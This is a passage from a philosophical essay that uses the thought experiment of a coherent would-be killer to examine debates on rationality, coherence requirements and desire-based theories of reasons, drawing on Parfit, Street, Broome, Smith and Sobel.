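Mark Schroeder and Kolodny object that the wide-scope rule treats the different ways of becoming coherent as equally good. Suppose the killer can't bring himself to intend the attack, so he persuades himself that the strangers will die anyway. He satisfies the rule by giving up B, but he gives it up through wishful thinking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. If she forms the intention because of the belief, she reasons in the normal direction, from what she thinks she ought to do to what she will do. If she drops the belief merely because she lacks the intention, her reasoning seems backwards. The narrow-scope rule reflects this difference because it requires her to form the intention, not to drop the belief.

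Broome and other defenders of wide scope reply that a rule can forbid a combination of attitudes without specifying which attitudes people may base on which. They add separate rules for that, including one against basing a belief on a wish. This seems good enough for the case of the killer who deceives himself, since we can say he satisfies one requirement and violates another. And it would be strange to tell Ava that giving up her belief would be irrational.

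Anyone who prefers narrow scope still has to deal with bootstrapping. Kolodny accepts that rationality imposes the requirement but denies that people always have a reason to meet it. "Rationality requires the killer to intend the attack" would then be like "the gang's code requires him to take revenge", in that it states a standard but leaves open whether anyone should meet it.

Schroeder instead distinguishes two senses of "ought". In a subjective sense, someone who reasonably mistakes petrol for gin ought to drink it, but in light of the facts he ought not to. On this proposal, the killer ought to attack in the subjective sense, but not in light of the facts.

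The comparison with the drinker is not very close, because the drinker has a false belief about his glass and the killer has no false belief about the strangers or his plan. To distinguish the two senses in the killer's case, we have to give him some other false belief, presumably that the killings are worth carrying out. But people may not always have such a belief about the ends they intend. Way mentions a man who decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife, and who still seems to be under some pressure to take the means. If the killer wants the deaths but has no view about whether they are worth bringing about, it is unclear how Schroeder's answer applies to him. Kolodny's answer to bootstrapping doesn't depend on what the killer thinks his ends are worth.

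### Scanlon's use of "irrational"

Scanlon proposes to keep the word "irrational" for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgements about their reasons. Someone who judges that he has conclusive reason to stop drinking, but doesn't intend to stop, is irrational. If someone has just as much reason to stop but can't see it, we might call him foolish or obtuse, but not irrational, because his attitudes don't conflict with his own judgements.

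We have assumed that the killer, like the drinker who sees no reason to stop, does not believe he ought to refrain. If the strangers' lives give him decisive reason to spare them, he is wrong about what to do and fails to see the considerations that matter most, but he is not irrational in Scanlon's sense. He would become irrational if he came to believe he ought to refrain and killed them anyway. A pang of conscience could therefore make him less rational. This sounds perverse if "irrational" is a judgment of the whole person, but Scanlon uses the word for one particular fault, which a man with no conscience may well lack.

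Broome argues for using the word "rationality" narrowly. He thinks that whether someone is rational depends only on what is in her mind, while her reasons can depend on things outside it, such as salmonella in her fish that she doesn't know about. The usual reply is that only the reasons available to her bear on whether she is rational. Neither the argument nor the reply helps the killer much, since he knows the relevant facts.

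### Is the dispute only about a word?

Parfit would call the killer irrational and Scanlon would not, but their disagreement seems to be mostly verbal. Without using the word "irrational", both can say that the killer's attitudes are consistent with one another, that he has decisive reason to spare the strangers, and that he knows the facts that give him this reason but is not moved by them. They may still differ over which failures are failures of reasoning.

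The same test gives a different result for other pairs, who will still disagree whatever words they use. Scanlon and a desire-based theorist will disagree about whether the strangers' deaths count against the attack for someone who doesn't mind them. Scanlon and a Kantian such as Korsgaard will disagree about whether the killer's will is consistent.

The ambiguity can also do damage when nobody notices it. Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, reconstructs Foot's 1972 argument roughly as follows:

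1. If moral requirements gave everyone reasons, it would always be irrational to violate them.
2. It is not always irrational to violate them.
3. Therefore moral requirements do not give everyone reasons.

The first premise is plausible if "irrational" means failing to respond to one's reasons, though even then it needs some qualification, since other reasons can outweigh a moral one. But Foot supports the second premise by saying that irrational people defeat their own purposes, which is a matter of coherence. Whichever meaning we use throughout the argument, she has left one premise undefended. Her conclusion may still be true. She could insist that a man who defeats none of his own purposes also ignores none of his reasons, but that is close to what she set out to prove.

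Worsnip himself holds that gross immorality is irrational as a response to reasons but need not be incoherent. He counts an act as grossly immoral only if the moral considerations against it outweigh everything in its favour, and he makes an exception for people who are ignorant through no fault of their own. On this view, the killer is coherent but responds irrationally to reasons.

He supports the distinction with the case of Ben, who badly wants to avoid doing wrong and eats meat. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because it makes animals suffer. Ben knows about the suffering but thinks, without good grounds, that it carries little moral weight. In one sense, he seems not to be irrational. A desire-based theorist cannot explain this by saying that Ben has no reason to stop, because stopping would serve his desire to avoid wrongdoing. An easier explanation is that his attitudes are coherent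 but he is failing to respond to a reason he has. The example shows that people can have a reason, culpably ignore it and still be coherent. It doesn't show that the killer has such a reason, since he, unlike Ben, has no wish to do right.

### Why be coherent?

Suppose the killer loses his nerve. He still intends the deaths and believes that they will happen only if he now intends to attack, but he doesn't form that intention. He is now incoherent, and everyone is safer as a result. In *Why Be Rational?*, Kolodny argues that people have no reason to be coherent as such, apart from their reasons for the particular attitudes involved.

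Some philosophers try to derive a reason for coherence from something else that people have reason to want. Korsgaard appeals to being an agent at all, and Michael Bratman to governing oneself. But one lapse doesn't stop the killer from being an agent, and it is not obvious that he has any reason to govern himself well in this project. A general tendency to be coherent may be useful, as good eyesight is, without being useful on every occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality raises the further difficulty that reasons for a belief bear on whether it is true, while reasons for an intention bear on whether the action is worth doing, so it is hard to see how a single reason could apply to both.

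Others say that incoherence is simply something to avoid, and that there is no deeper explanation. Kolodny finds it fetishistic to aim at coherence for its own sake. People ordinarily adopt a belief because the evidence supports it, and don't treat its fit with their other beliefs as an extra reason to hold it.

If there were a reason to be coherent, bootstrapping might also return. Kieran Setiya considers people who are psychologically unable to change their ends or their beliefs. If the killer is like that, he can become coherent only by intending the attack. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, then he ought to intend the attack, even on the wide-scope rule. Broome rejects the principle about means. Bratman suggests that the reason to be coherent lapses when the agent can't change his attitudes.

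Kolodny avoids all this, but he has to explain why incoherence seems to be a fault. He thinks it seems so because of the agent's own beliefs about reasons. When we tell someone that rationality requires something of them, we are pointing out what they already believe they have conclusive reason to do, and to them that feels like a genuine demand.

This explanation works well for people who defy their own judgement and less well for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up this intention. Instead she comes to intend to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to kill him. She has gone against her own judgement, yet she also seems to have satisfied some requirement that she was violating before, and Kolodny's account doesn't identify it. The killer who loses his nerve is also awkward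 for Kolodny, because the killer seems incoherent although he has no judgement about what he ought to do. Kolodny might answer that anyone who can see that he is incoherent ought to form a view about which of his attitudes to change. That may be right, but the killer seems to be incoherent even before he forms that view.

Worsnip thinks the reason to be coherent is a reason to treat incoherent combinations as off-limits when deciding what to do. The killer should rule out intending the deaths without intending the attack, but this gives him no reason to choose the attack over giving up his end. Worsnip holds that it is simply fitting to deliberate this way, which will probably not satisfy someone who shares Kolodny's doubts.

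### Kiesewetter's reply

In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), Benjamin Kiesewetter rejects an assumption behind Kolodny's question. He holds that rationality is responding correctly to available reasons, and that there are no separate requirements of coherence. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan reads him and Errol Lord as denying that any such requirements are fundamental. On this view, nobody needs a further reason to be rational, because it would be a reason to do what they already have reason to do.

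Kiesewetter argues that there appear to be coherence requirements because incoherence guarantees that at least one of a person's attitudes is out of line with their reasons. If someone believes both p and not-p, at least one of the beliefs must lack sufficient support, because no body of evidence sufficiently supports both. Similarly, if the killer intends the deaths, believes that he must intend the attack, and doesn't intend it, then at least one of these attitudes is supposed to be out of line with his reasons. If his reasons favour sparing the strangers, the attitude at fault is his intention to kill them.

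Merely permissible ends are a harder case. Suppose you may go to the supermarket but don't have to, and your evidence shows that you must get on your bike to get there. Your reasons allow you to intend the trip and support the belief about the bike. Since you don't have to go, they also seem to allow you not to intend to get on the bike. Each of these seems acceptable by itself, but the combination is incoherent. Kiesewetter replies, drawing on Bratman, that people who keep intentions they won't carry out are liable to waste time and effort on them, which is a reason against the combination. That is plausible for the supermarket trip, but the waste may sometimes be tiny even though the incoherence is just as clear.

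If Kiesewetter is right, we can't split the verdict on the killer as Worsnip does, because the killer's coherence doesn't count toward his rationality. Whether he is rational depends entirely on what reasons he has. If the strangers' lives give him decisive reason to refrain, he is irrational without qualification. If all reasons came from desires, his attack could be fully rational. Kiesewetter's account of coherence is compatible with either view, so whether rationality is relative to the agent's values would depend on where reasons come from.

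The account does have trouble with a killer who recovers his nerve. Suppose he starts to intend the attack again, though he has decisive reason to spare the strangers. He now has two intentions that his reasons oppose instead of one, yet he seems to have become more coherent. It is hard to see what Kiesewetter could credit him with, except no longer wasting effort on a murder he wasn't going to commit.

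## Whether a coherent agent could have murder as a final end

So far we have assumed that the killer is coherent, but perhaps nobody like him could be. If murder as a final end always conflicted with something else in the person's mind, or if the person would always give it up after careful reflection with full information, even an instrumentalist would have to call the killing irrational. Critics of the killer would then not need to appeal to reasons that apply regardless of what people want.

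Philosophers test this idea on imaginary agents with repugnant or bizarre final values who make no error of fact, logic or coherence. Sharon Street calls them ideally coherent eccentrics, and one of the best known is a danger only to himself.

### Future Tuesday Indifference

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who cares equally about his pains and pleasures on every future day except Tuesdays. He doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays, but when Tuesday comes, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt more and that he is the one who will feel it, and he has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays.

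Parfit claims that this pattern of concern is irrational. How much a pain will hurt is relevant to whether to avoid it, but the name of the day is not.

The man's preferences are consistent with expected utility theory. Suppose that for him a pain on a future Tuesday has a utility of 0, and any other pain has a utility of minus its strength. An agony of strength 10 next Tuesday then has a utility of 0, and a pain of strength 2 next Wednesday has a utility of −2. If he chooses the agony in advance, he maximises his expected utility. So if Parfit is right, a preference can be irrational because of what it is a preference for, and instrumentalism is false.

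Even if the man in Parfit's Tuesday case is irrational, it would not follow that the killer is. The Tuesday man's fault, if he has one, is that he makes a distinction where there is no important difference. We prefer simple theories to theories with arbitrary exceptions, and we might hold final values to the same standard. But a man who wants everybody dead makes fewer distinctions than a mother who cares most about her own children. Parfit's case threatens the general claim that final values are beyond rational criticism, but someone who wanted to criticise the killer's end would still have to say what is wrong with it.

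### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Street, a constructivist about reasons, defended the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to the blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), she holds that a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. So if all the man's judgements support ignoring future Tuesdays, he has no reason to worry about them. Street thinks this sounds absurd mainly because we have not imagined the man in enough detail.

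Suppose the man's concerns change at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's point that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. On Monday he might pay a dollar to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, although it will hurt far more. On Tuesday morning he would pay another dollar to move it back. It is almost as if someone else took over his body every Tuesday. If we dislike what he does on Monday, we may be objecting to his inflicting agony on someone who doesn't consent, rather than to his attitude to his own pain.

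Alternatively, he may be indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Street imagines Indy, whose mind goes through a weekly cycle, perhaps because of a strange evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels pain but stays calm about it, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. He doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so scheduling his operations for Tuesdays is no longer obviously irrational.

Chappell objects that Indy doesn't really care what day it is. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. He prefers to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, which is an ordinary preference.

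Chappell therefore proposes a third interpretation. The man's mind works the same way every day, and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain is as agonising for him as ever. To separate him from Indy, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

- Intense suffering on Tuesday, with the man brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
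- Moderate suffering on Wednesday.

Someone who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and his concern hasn't come up before. If he chooses the intense suffering, his monk-like calm no longer makes him seem reasonable, because he knows he won't have it.

Street's defenders could point out that the man in the machine will be desperate for the pain to stop, so his earlier and later selves conflict again. But this conflict differs from the one at midnight, since he wants the pain to stop only because he has the date wrong. Once he learns the date, he will stand by his choice.

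Chappell seems to be right that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. But he concludes only that real indifference to Tuesdays seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever, and he doesn't identify an inconsistency in it. The man who chooses the intense suffering knows exactly what will happen to him, and his choice fits all his preferences. So he isn't inconsistent, and if he is irrational, it is because of what he prefers. Anyone who trusts the intuition has a counterexample to instrumentalism. Others can still reject the intuition, but they have lost one way of explaining it away.

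Some philosophers who think that all reasons come from desires would agree with Parfit about the man who changes at midnight. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses David Sobel's principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring it about. The man will hate the agony on Tuesday, so he will have a reason to avoid it then, and on Sobel's principle he already has one on Monday. Street is among those who count only present desires.

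Shemmer objects that Sobel assumes without argument that a person's future concerns count now. Shemmer imagines someone who will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money, and doubts that this person must already work towards a life that doesn't yet attract him. He thinks future reasons only sometimes give us present reasons.

The outcome of this dispute matters little to the killer's case. Sobel's principle helps in the Tuesday man's case because he is the one who will suffer. The killer's victims are other people, so unless he will come to regret the killings, none of his future desires count against the killings.

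### Caligula

Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula is closer to the killer. This Caligula aims only at other people's suffering, and his beliefs and values contain no mistake or conflict. *Objectivity and Truth*, which summarises a later paper of Street's, describes a version of him who values torturing children. Kantians deny that such an agent could exist. Street's realist opponents, who think moral values exist independently of anyone's attitudes, say he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values. Street thinks he could exist and accepts that he could have a reason to torture. If nothing he values counts against the torture, it is hard to see how she could deny that he has most reason to do it.

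Her critics take this as a refutation:

1. If an agent's reasons depend only on his own values, the coherent Caligula has most reason to torture children.
2. He does not have most reason to torture children.
3. Therefore an agent's reasons do not depend only on his own values.

Street accepts the first premise and rejects the second. The legal theorist Ronald Dworkin argued that only realism can support the conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere. He argued that this makes realism more plausible than its rivals, even if realists cannot explain how people come to know moral truths.

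Street replies that actual human beings are very unlikely to meet the conditions, since all of Caligula's beliefs and values have to be in perfect harmony. She also thinks his having such reasons would seem less strange if we imagined him in full and vivid detail. Finally, she argues that his reasons are not ours, so we can condemn him, and we would be within our rights to stop him.

The appeal to vivid detail seems weaker here than in the Tuesday case. Indy seemed less irrational because the details showed that the person in pain did not suffer much. No detail about Caligula's mind makes the children suffer less. We might come to understand how torture could be the only thing that matters to him, as we might with a very alien creature, and still be sure that he ought not to do it.

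Street also separates moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. According to a reader's comment on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), she asks us to set aside our linguistic intuitions about strictly moral reasons when we judge what Caligula has reason to do. This is close to Foot's position in 1972, since Caligula can be a moral monster without ignoring any reason he has. But the reader objects that Caligula seems not to be morally good, whatever anyone's attitudes are. If so, some moral truths don't depend on attitudes, and constructivists can accept them only by denying that they are truths about reasons or value. The reader isn't sure this is a problem, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped Street's theory would explain what is wrong with Caligula.

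There may be another reason the second premise seems so obvious. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard distinguishes tastes from ideals. His dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Most people probably share this ideal. When they imagine being Caligula, they want not to torture anyone, and they may mistake this wish for an insight into his reasons. Their judgement could still be correct even if it comes from an ideal.

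Some Humeans may prefer to concede less than Street does. In *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder (2007) argues that the objection that Humean theories allow too many reasons depends on Proportionalism, which says roughly that a reason weighs more the stronger the desire behind it and the better the act would serve that desire. A Humean who rejects Proportionalism can say that Caligula has some reason to torture but not a weighty one. They must then explain what else gives reasons their weight. Since Caligula wants nothing except others' suffering, it is not obvious how an explanation that appeals only to his own attitudes could make the reason light.

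Street's broader defence is that realism has a worse problem. Evolution shaped people's capacity for moral judgement, and she argues that realists cannot explain why it should have led people to moral truths that are independent of their attitudes. If she is right, it may be reasonable to accept her view despite its unwelcome result about an imaginary Caligula. But the case still counts against her view, even if other considerations outweigh it.

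### Broome's Maurice

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, challenges the usual instrumentalist assumption that consistency is neutral about what people want. He uses "Humean" for anyone who believes that no individual preference can be irrational. Unlike extreme Humeans, moderate Humeans also believe that some sets of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Instrumentalists who accept the axioms of expected utility theory are moderate Humeans.

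Broome's example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday:

- Between home and Rome, he chooses home, because sightseeing bores him.
- Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountains frighten him.
- Between mountaineering and home, he chooses mountaineering, because it would be cowardly to stay at home.

If H is home, R is Rome, M is mountaineering and > means "he prefers", then H > R, R > M and M > H. These preferences violate transitivity, so a moderate Humean seems to have to call Maurice irrational. But Maurice can reply that "home" covers two different outcomes. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome (H₁) is just a quiet week. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering (H₂) is a quiet week and an act of cowardice. His preferences are then transitive:

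H₁ > R > M > H₂

That sounds reasonable, but anyone whose choices go round in a circle could say something similar. Suppose we always describe an option partly by what the person turned down to get it. The three choices between pairs of holidays then involve six different options, and none appears in more than one choice. Transitivity applies only when the same option appears in more than one comparison, so no pattern of choices could violate it, and the moderate Humean would have become an extreme one.

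To avoid this, we need a limit on redescription. Broome considers two:

- We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them.
- We may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes when nothing about the difference justifies a preference.

Either limit would restore transitivity. If Maurice had to be indifferent between H₁ and H₂, for example, he could not also rank H₁ above R, R above M and M above H₂, because transitivity would require him to prefer H₁ to H₂. But to apply either limit, we have to say which differences it is rational to care about. That means ruling out some preferences because of their content, which Humeans say we cannot do. So coherence either excludes almost nothing or depends on judgements about what is worth preferring.

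James Dreier replied on behalf of the moderate Humean in 1996. He suggested asking Maurice whether he cares about the difference between one week at home and another. If Maurice would prefer a quiet week at home, with no mountaineering trip to turn down, to mountaineering, his choices make sense. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it but didn't care about the difference, he is irrational. On this proposal, Maurice's own attitudes set the limit, and nobody has to judge whether cowardice is worth avoiding.

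*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) also defends moderate Humeans, but finds fault with Dreier's test. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would fail Dreier's test because she prefers the mountains to any week at home, yet she seems as reasonable as Maurice. In her case we should distinguish going to Rome when she could have stayed at home from going when she could not. The paper proposes that in decision theory, the description of a choice is assumed to include everything the agent cares about. The theory can then be used to work out what the agent should do given that description, but not whether the description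 is legitimate.

This reply seems to save the moderate Humean, as long as we can find out what people care about by some means other than watching what they choose. Nobody can ever choose between H₁ and H₂, since each involves a different rejected alternative. If preferences were nothing more than choices, a doctrine that Hubin rejects, there would be no fact about which of the two Maurice prefers. Still, this account requires very little for preferences to be consistent. Someone who sincerely cared about a trivial difference between one week at home and another could escape the charge of circularity, just as Arnold does at the spa.

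Suppose Broome is right anyway, and rationality requires indifference between outcomes when nothing about the difference justifies a preference. The Tuesday man is then probably irrational, because the two pains are equally bad and differ only in the day of the week. The killer is harder to criticise. His preferences are transitive on the simplest description of his options, and there is plainly an important difference between strangers living and strangers dying. Since the rule forbids preferences only where no relevant difference exists, we need a further principle to establish which outcome he should prefer.

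### Whether reflection would bring agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that fully rational agents would converge in their desires. On his view, if the killer and his twin reasoned well enough for long enough, they would come to want the same things, and presumably neither would want strangers to die.

*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) sets out what Smith meant by full rationality. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. To deliberate correctly, he must imagine his options adequately, make no mistakes about means and ends, and be free of depression, apathy and similar conditions. He must also care whether his desires as a whole are coherent and justified. These standards don't mention any particular desire. If we refused to call anyone fully rational until he had stopped wanting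 to kill, we would guarantee that rational agents' desires converge, but we would learn nothing about the power of reasoning.

Smith needs the agents to want the same things for themselves, and agreement about each person's reasons does not establish that. They might all agree that the killer has a reason to attack and that his twin has a reason not to. An instrumentalist would expect that much agreement from any well-informed group who accepted instrumentalism.

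Smith answered the objection that rational agents need not agree about matters of taste, such as ice cream, by counting a person's tastes as part of his circumstances. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar would give him a reason to go there. So two people with different tastes can still agree about what to do given each set of tastes.

Sobel thinks this is a clever way to deal with tastes, but it raises a problem about ideals. If rational agents treated every preference as a taste, they would all agree that if they wanted strangers dead, they should kill them, and this convergence would favour the killer. Smith therefore needs fully rational agents to treat some preferences as ideals in Gibbard's sense, to agree on which ones those are, and to share the same ideals. Ideals need not be moral. Some people want to dress fashionably even in situations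 where they no longer care about fashion, and they don't think others are irrational for not sharing this ideal. Full convergence would have to eliminate such personal ideals too.

Smith also argued that without convergence there would be no reasons at all. He thought that if my reasons depended on the desires I happened to start with, they would depend on something arbitrary, and arbitrary facts don't justify anything. Sobel replies that his liking for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this sense, since he could rationally lack it, but still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. He finds it hard to believe that he would have no reason to avoid pain just because other rational agents had different desires. Oddly, Smith's view also implies that if the killer in our example remained unmoved after perfect deliberation, he would have no reason to kill, but nobody would have a reason to stop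 him either.

Smith offered evidence that agents would converge. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and he thought the best explanation was that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. He added that those who focus on disagreement overlook how much people agree. He also argued that argument has helped end disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's, and that some disputes persist because people reason badly.

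Sobel doubts that the history shows this. People have often reached agreement through arguments that contained factual or logical mistakes, or with people who were in no position to object. Many of them already shared a culture, a moral education and a moral vocabulary. Some speakers were persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. Smith agreed with Parfit that belief in God had held back moral reasoning. If so, Sobel says, much of the historical agreement depended on religious authority and is weak evidence of what well-informed people would conclude without that authority.

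Convergence would rule out the killer only if it included every possible agent, however different their starting points. Sobel remarks that agreement among actual people isn't enough, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". He asks for cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree. Even such cases would be only modest evidence about the killer, because people in all cultures share much that he may lack.

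A defender of Smith might say that we have no proof that ideal reasoners would converge in their beliefs about mathematics or logic either. But beliefs aim at truth, which gives us some reason to expect people who correct their mistakes to reach the same ones. If Hume is right that desires are neither true nor false, it is unclear what would make them converge. Smith answered that desires follow beliefs about what is desirable, because it is incoherent to be convinced that an outcome is worth wanting and still not want it. If argument led people to agree about what is desirable, their desires would therefore converge too.

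Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now concedes that this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises, find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them and bring their own views into balance. Shinger ends up with utilitarian desires, and Shcanlon with desires that fit a contractualist theory on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. To say which of them, if either, is an ideal reasoner, we need to know which of them started from credible premises. It would be circular to answer that credible premises are those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because Smith had defined what is desirable as what ideal reasoners would converge on wanting. In 1994 he had tried to disqualify people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now says he never showed how to identify either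 fault without assuming which conclusions were correct.

The killer could join Singer and Scanlon, starting from the premise that strangers' deaths are desirable. Each side would reject the other's premises. Smith's 1994 account does not explain why the killer would be the one reasoning badly without assuming that his conclusion is wrong. Smith still thinks that all reflective agents are subject to moral requirements, but he now argues for this from the nature of agency.

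## The view that reasons do not depend on desires

So far, nothing in the killer's own attitudes gives us grounds to call him irrational. His preferences are coherent, and Smith no longer claims that reflection would have to change them. Philosophers who think that reasons do not depend on desires, often called objectivists, look instead at what he would do to the strangers. If he attacks, the strangers will be terrified and in pain, and they will lose the rest of their lives. Objectivists hold that these facts count against the attack whatever he wants.

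Wallace and Kiesewetter describe the realist form of this view. It holds that facts about what people have reason to do exist before anyone deliberates, and that good deliberation has to fit those facts. In Parfit's version, the facts that make an aim worth achieving give people a reason to want it and to pursue it. Wanting it adds no further reason, so the killer's wish does not itself count in favour of the attack.

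### From a reason to a charge of irrationality

People can act against strong reasons without being irrational, like the man whose barman passed off petrol as gin. Nor does it follow from the wrongness of the killing that the killer is irrational, as Foot pointed out in 1972. To reach that verdict, an objectivist needs four claims:

1. The strangers' suffering and deaths give the killer a reason not to attack, whatever he wants.
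2. This reason outweighs everything in favour of attacking.
3. He is in a position to respond to it.
4. Failing to respond to such a reason is irrational, and not just some other kind of fault.

We have described the killer as knowing what he will do to his victims, so the third claim seems true. Whether the fourth is true depends partly on how we use the word "irrational", which Scanlon would reserve for people who go against their own judgement.

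The second claim needs more support than it may seem. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues that when one act would be better impartially and another better for the agent, the agent often has sufficient reason to do either. A man who can save either himself or several strangers may rationally save himself. So we cannot show that the killer has decisive reason to refrain just by adding up the harm. But the killer gains very little from the attack, perhaps some enjoyment, and it is hard to believe that this could be sufficient reason to kill anyone. Someone who killed a stranger to save his own life would be a harder case.

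Instrumentalists reject the first claim. Parfit's best-known argument against them doesn't mention other people at all.

### The agony argument

In *On What Matters*, Parfit calls desire-based theories "subjective". Sobel (2011), in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, takes the following to be Parfit's favourite argument against them:

1. If a subjective theory is true, a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve his present desires, or the desires he would now have after ideal deliberation.
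2. Someone could know that he will be in agony later and have no such desire that avoiding the agony would serve.
3. So if a subjective theory is true, this person has no reason to avoid the agony.
4. He does have a reason to avoid it.
5. Therefore no subjective theory is true.

One objection to the second premise is that a state isn't agony unless the person in it desperately wants it to stop. Parfit agrees, but he points out that the person will have this desire during the agony. Before then, the person may know that he will have it and still not care.

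One might also say that this future desire already gives him a reason. Parfit replies that subjectivists can't say this, because they count only present desires. In his 2001 paper, Parfit describes a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future and still wouldn't after thinking carefully about the facts. If she gets lung cancer, her illness will frustrate many strong desires. Parfit thinks that anyone who cites those desires as a reason for her to stop smoking now has given up the desire-based theory and is saying that she ought to care about her future well-being even though she doesn't.

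Parfit's use of the person's own agony as an example makes sense. As Sobel notes, many subjectivists already accept that people have reason to be moral only if they happen to care about something that morality serves. It is much harder to accept that people have reason to avoid agony only if they happen to care now about avoiding it.

### Subjectivist replies

Street rejects the fourth premise. As Shemmer explains her view, most people care now about their future agony and find it hard to imagine not caring, so they wrongly generalise from their own case. On this view, if we managed to imagine a consistent person who didn't care about his future agony, we would stop thinking that he had a reason to avoid it. Perhaps some people would, but many who have tried to imagine such a person remain convinced that he is making a terrible mistake.

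Smith tried to explain the mistake in terms of coherence. He argued that someone who minds agony today but not agony next year draws an arbitrary distinction and has desires that are less unified than they could be. According to Sobel, Parfit answers that a preference is arbitrary only when no fact about the two things gives us a reason to prefer one of them. Subjectivists deny that facts about the things ever give such reasons, so they can't use this idea of arbitrariness to criticise someone who doesn't mind future agony. Broome's argument about Maurice raised much the same difficulty.

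Sobel agrees with Parfit that the indifferent man has a reason to avoid the agony, but thinks a subjectivist can explain why. To do this, he must first show that agony involves a desire. Parfit holds that a state is agony because the person in it intensely dislikes a sensation, and he denies that disliking is a kind of desire. One of his reasons is that people can want to avoid a pain next year but can dislike only what they are feeling now. Another is that a dislike cannot be fulfilled, whereas a person's wish not to be in a state he dislikes can be fulfilled if the sensation stops or if he stops disliking it.

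Sobel replies that this shows only that dislikes differ from one kind of desire, and they may still be desires of another kind. If someone wants to smell a flower, she doesn't get what she wants by ceasing to care about it. He adds that dislikes would be an especially good source of reasons for a subjectivist. Subjectivists usually give most authority to well-informed desires, and nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it.

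Parfit could concede this point and still keep his theory. Chris Heathwood argues that pleasure may consist in desire even though desires never provide reasons. If he is right, a pleasant experience gives us a reason because it is pleasant, even if our wanting it makes it pleasant.

Sobel still has to explain why a desire that someone will have next year matters now. He does this with the principle that future reasons also give people reasons now. Parfit would object that subjectivists aren't entitled to this principle, because it applies even to people who don't care about their future desires. Sobel answers that every subjectivist theory contains a principle of this kind. Subjectivists have never thought, for instance, that desires provide reasons only to people who want them to. His principle also doesn't require anyone to want anything in particular, since the future reasons it covers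 all come from desires that the person will have. If Parfit still insisted that the result wasn't subjectivism, Sobel would advise subjectivists to keep the view without the label.

Sobel seems to be right that the label doesn't matter much. Shemmer objects that Sobel has given no reason to accept the principle. Sobel says that people serve their own concerns by following it, but the dispute is about whether their future concerns count now. Sobel also argues that a person remains the same person over time. Shemmer replies that his birthday in ten years will be his own birthday too, and that this is no reason to celebrate it today. If identity over time were enough, past desires would count as well. A man who once wanted to dig a ditch to protect his house from floods would still have a reason to dig it after a hurricane had destroyed the house.

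Shemmer also asks how much a future reason should weigh. Nobody cares as much about agony in sixty years as about agony today, and people differ enormously in how much less they care. Uncertainty about the future explains some of this, but he doubts it explains all of it. He sees no good argument that giving a future reason half the weight of a present one is more or less rational than giving it two thirds.

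He himself holds that only present desires can be sources of reasons, but also that people are often wrong about what they now care about. He gives the example of Ilya, who is twenty and planning a road trip. Ilya expects his friends to urge him to drive faster, and he knows that under this pressure he will underrate how much his future matters to him. He therefore decides in advance to treat his future reasons as important and to make this policy hard to revoke, much as a constitution may require a two-thirds majority for an amendment. He will have hours on the road to reconsider, but he should still keep to the policy, because the pressure would distort his reconsideration too.

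This is a believable account of why prudent people treat the future as they do. But it gives Ilya a reason to be careful only because he does care about his future. Parfit's man doesn't care about his, so Shemmer's theory seems to imply that he has no reason to avoid the agony. Anyone sure that he has such a reason has to choose between Sobel and Parfit, and the agony argument alone doesn't rule out Sobel's view.

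### From one's own agony to other people's

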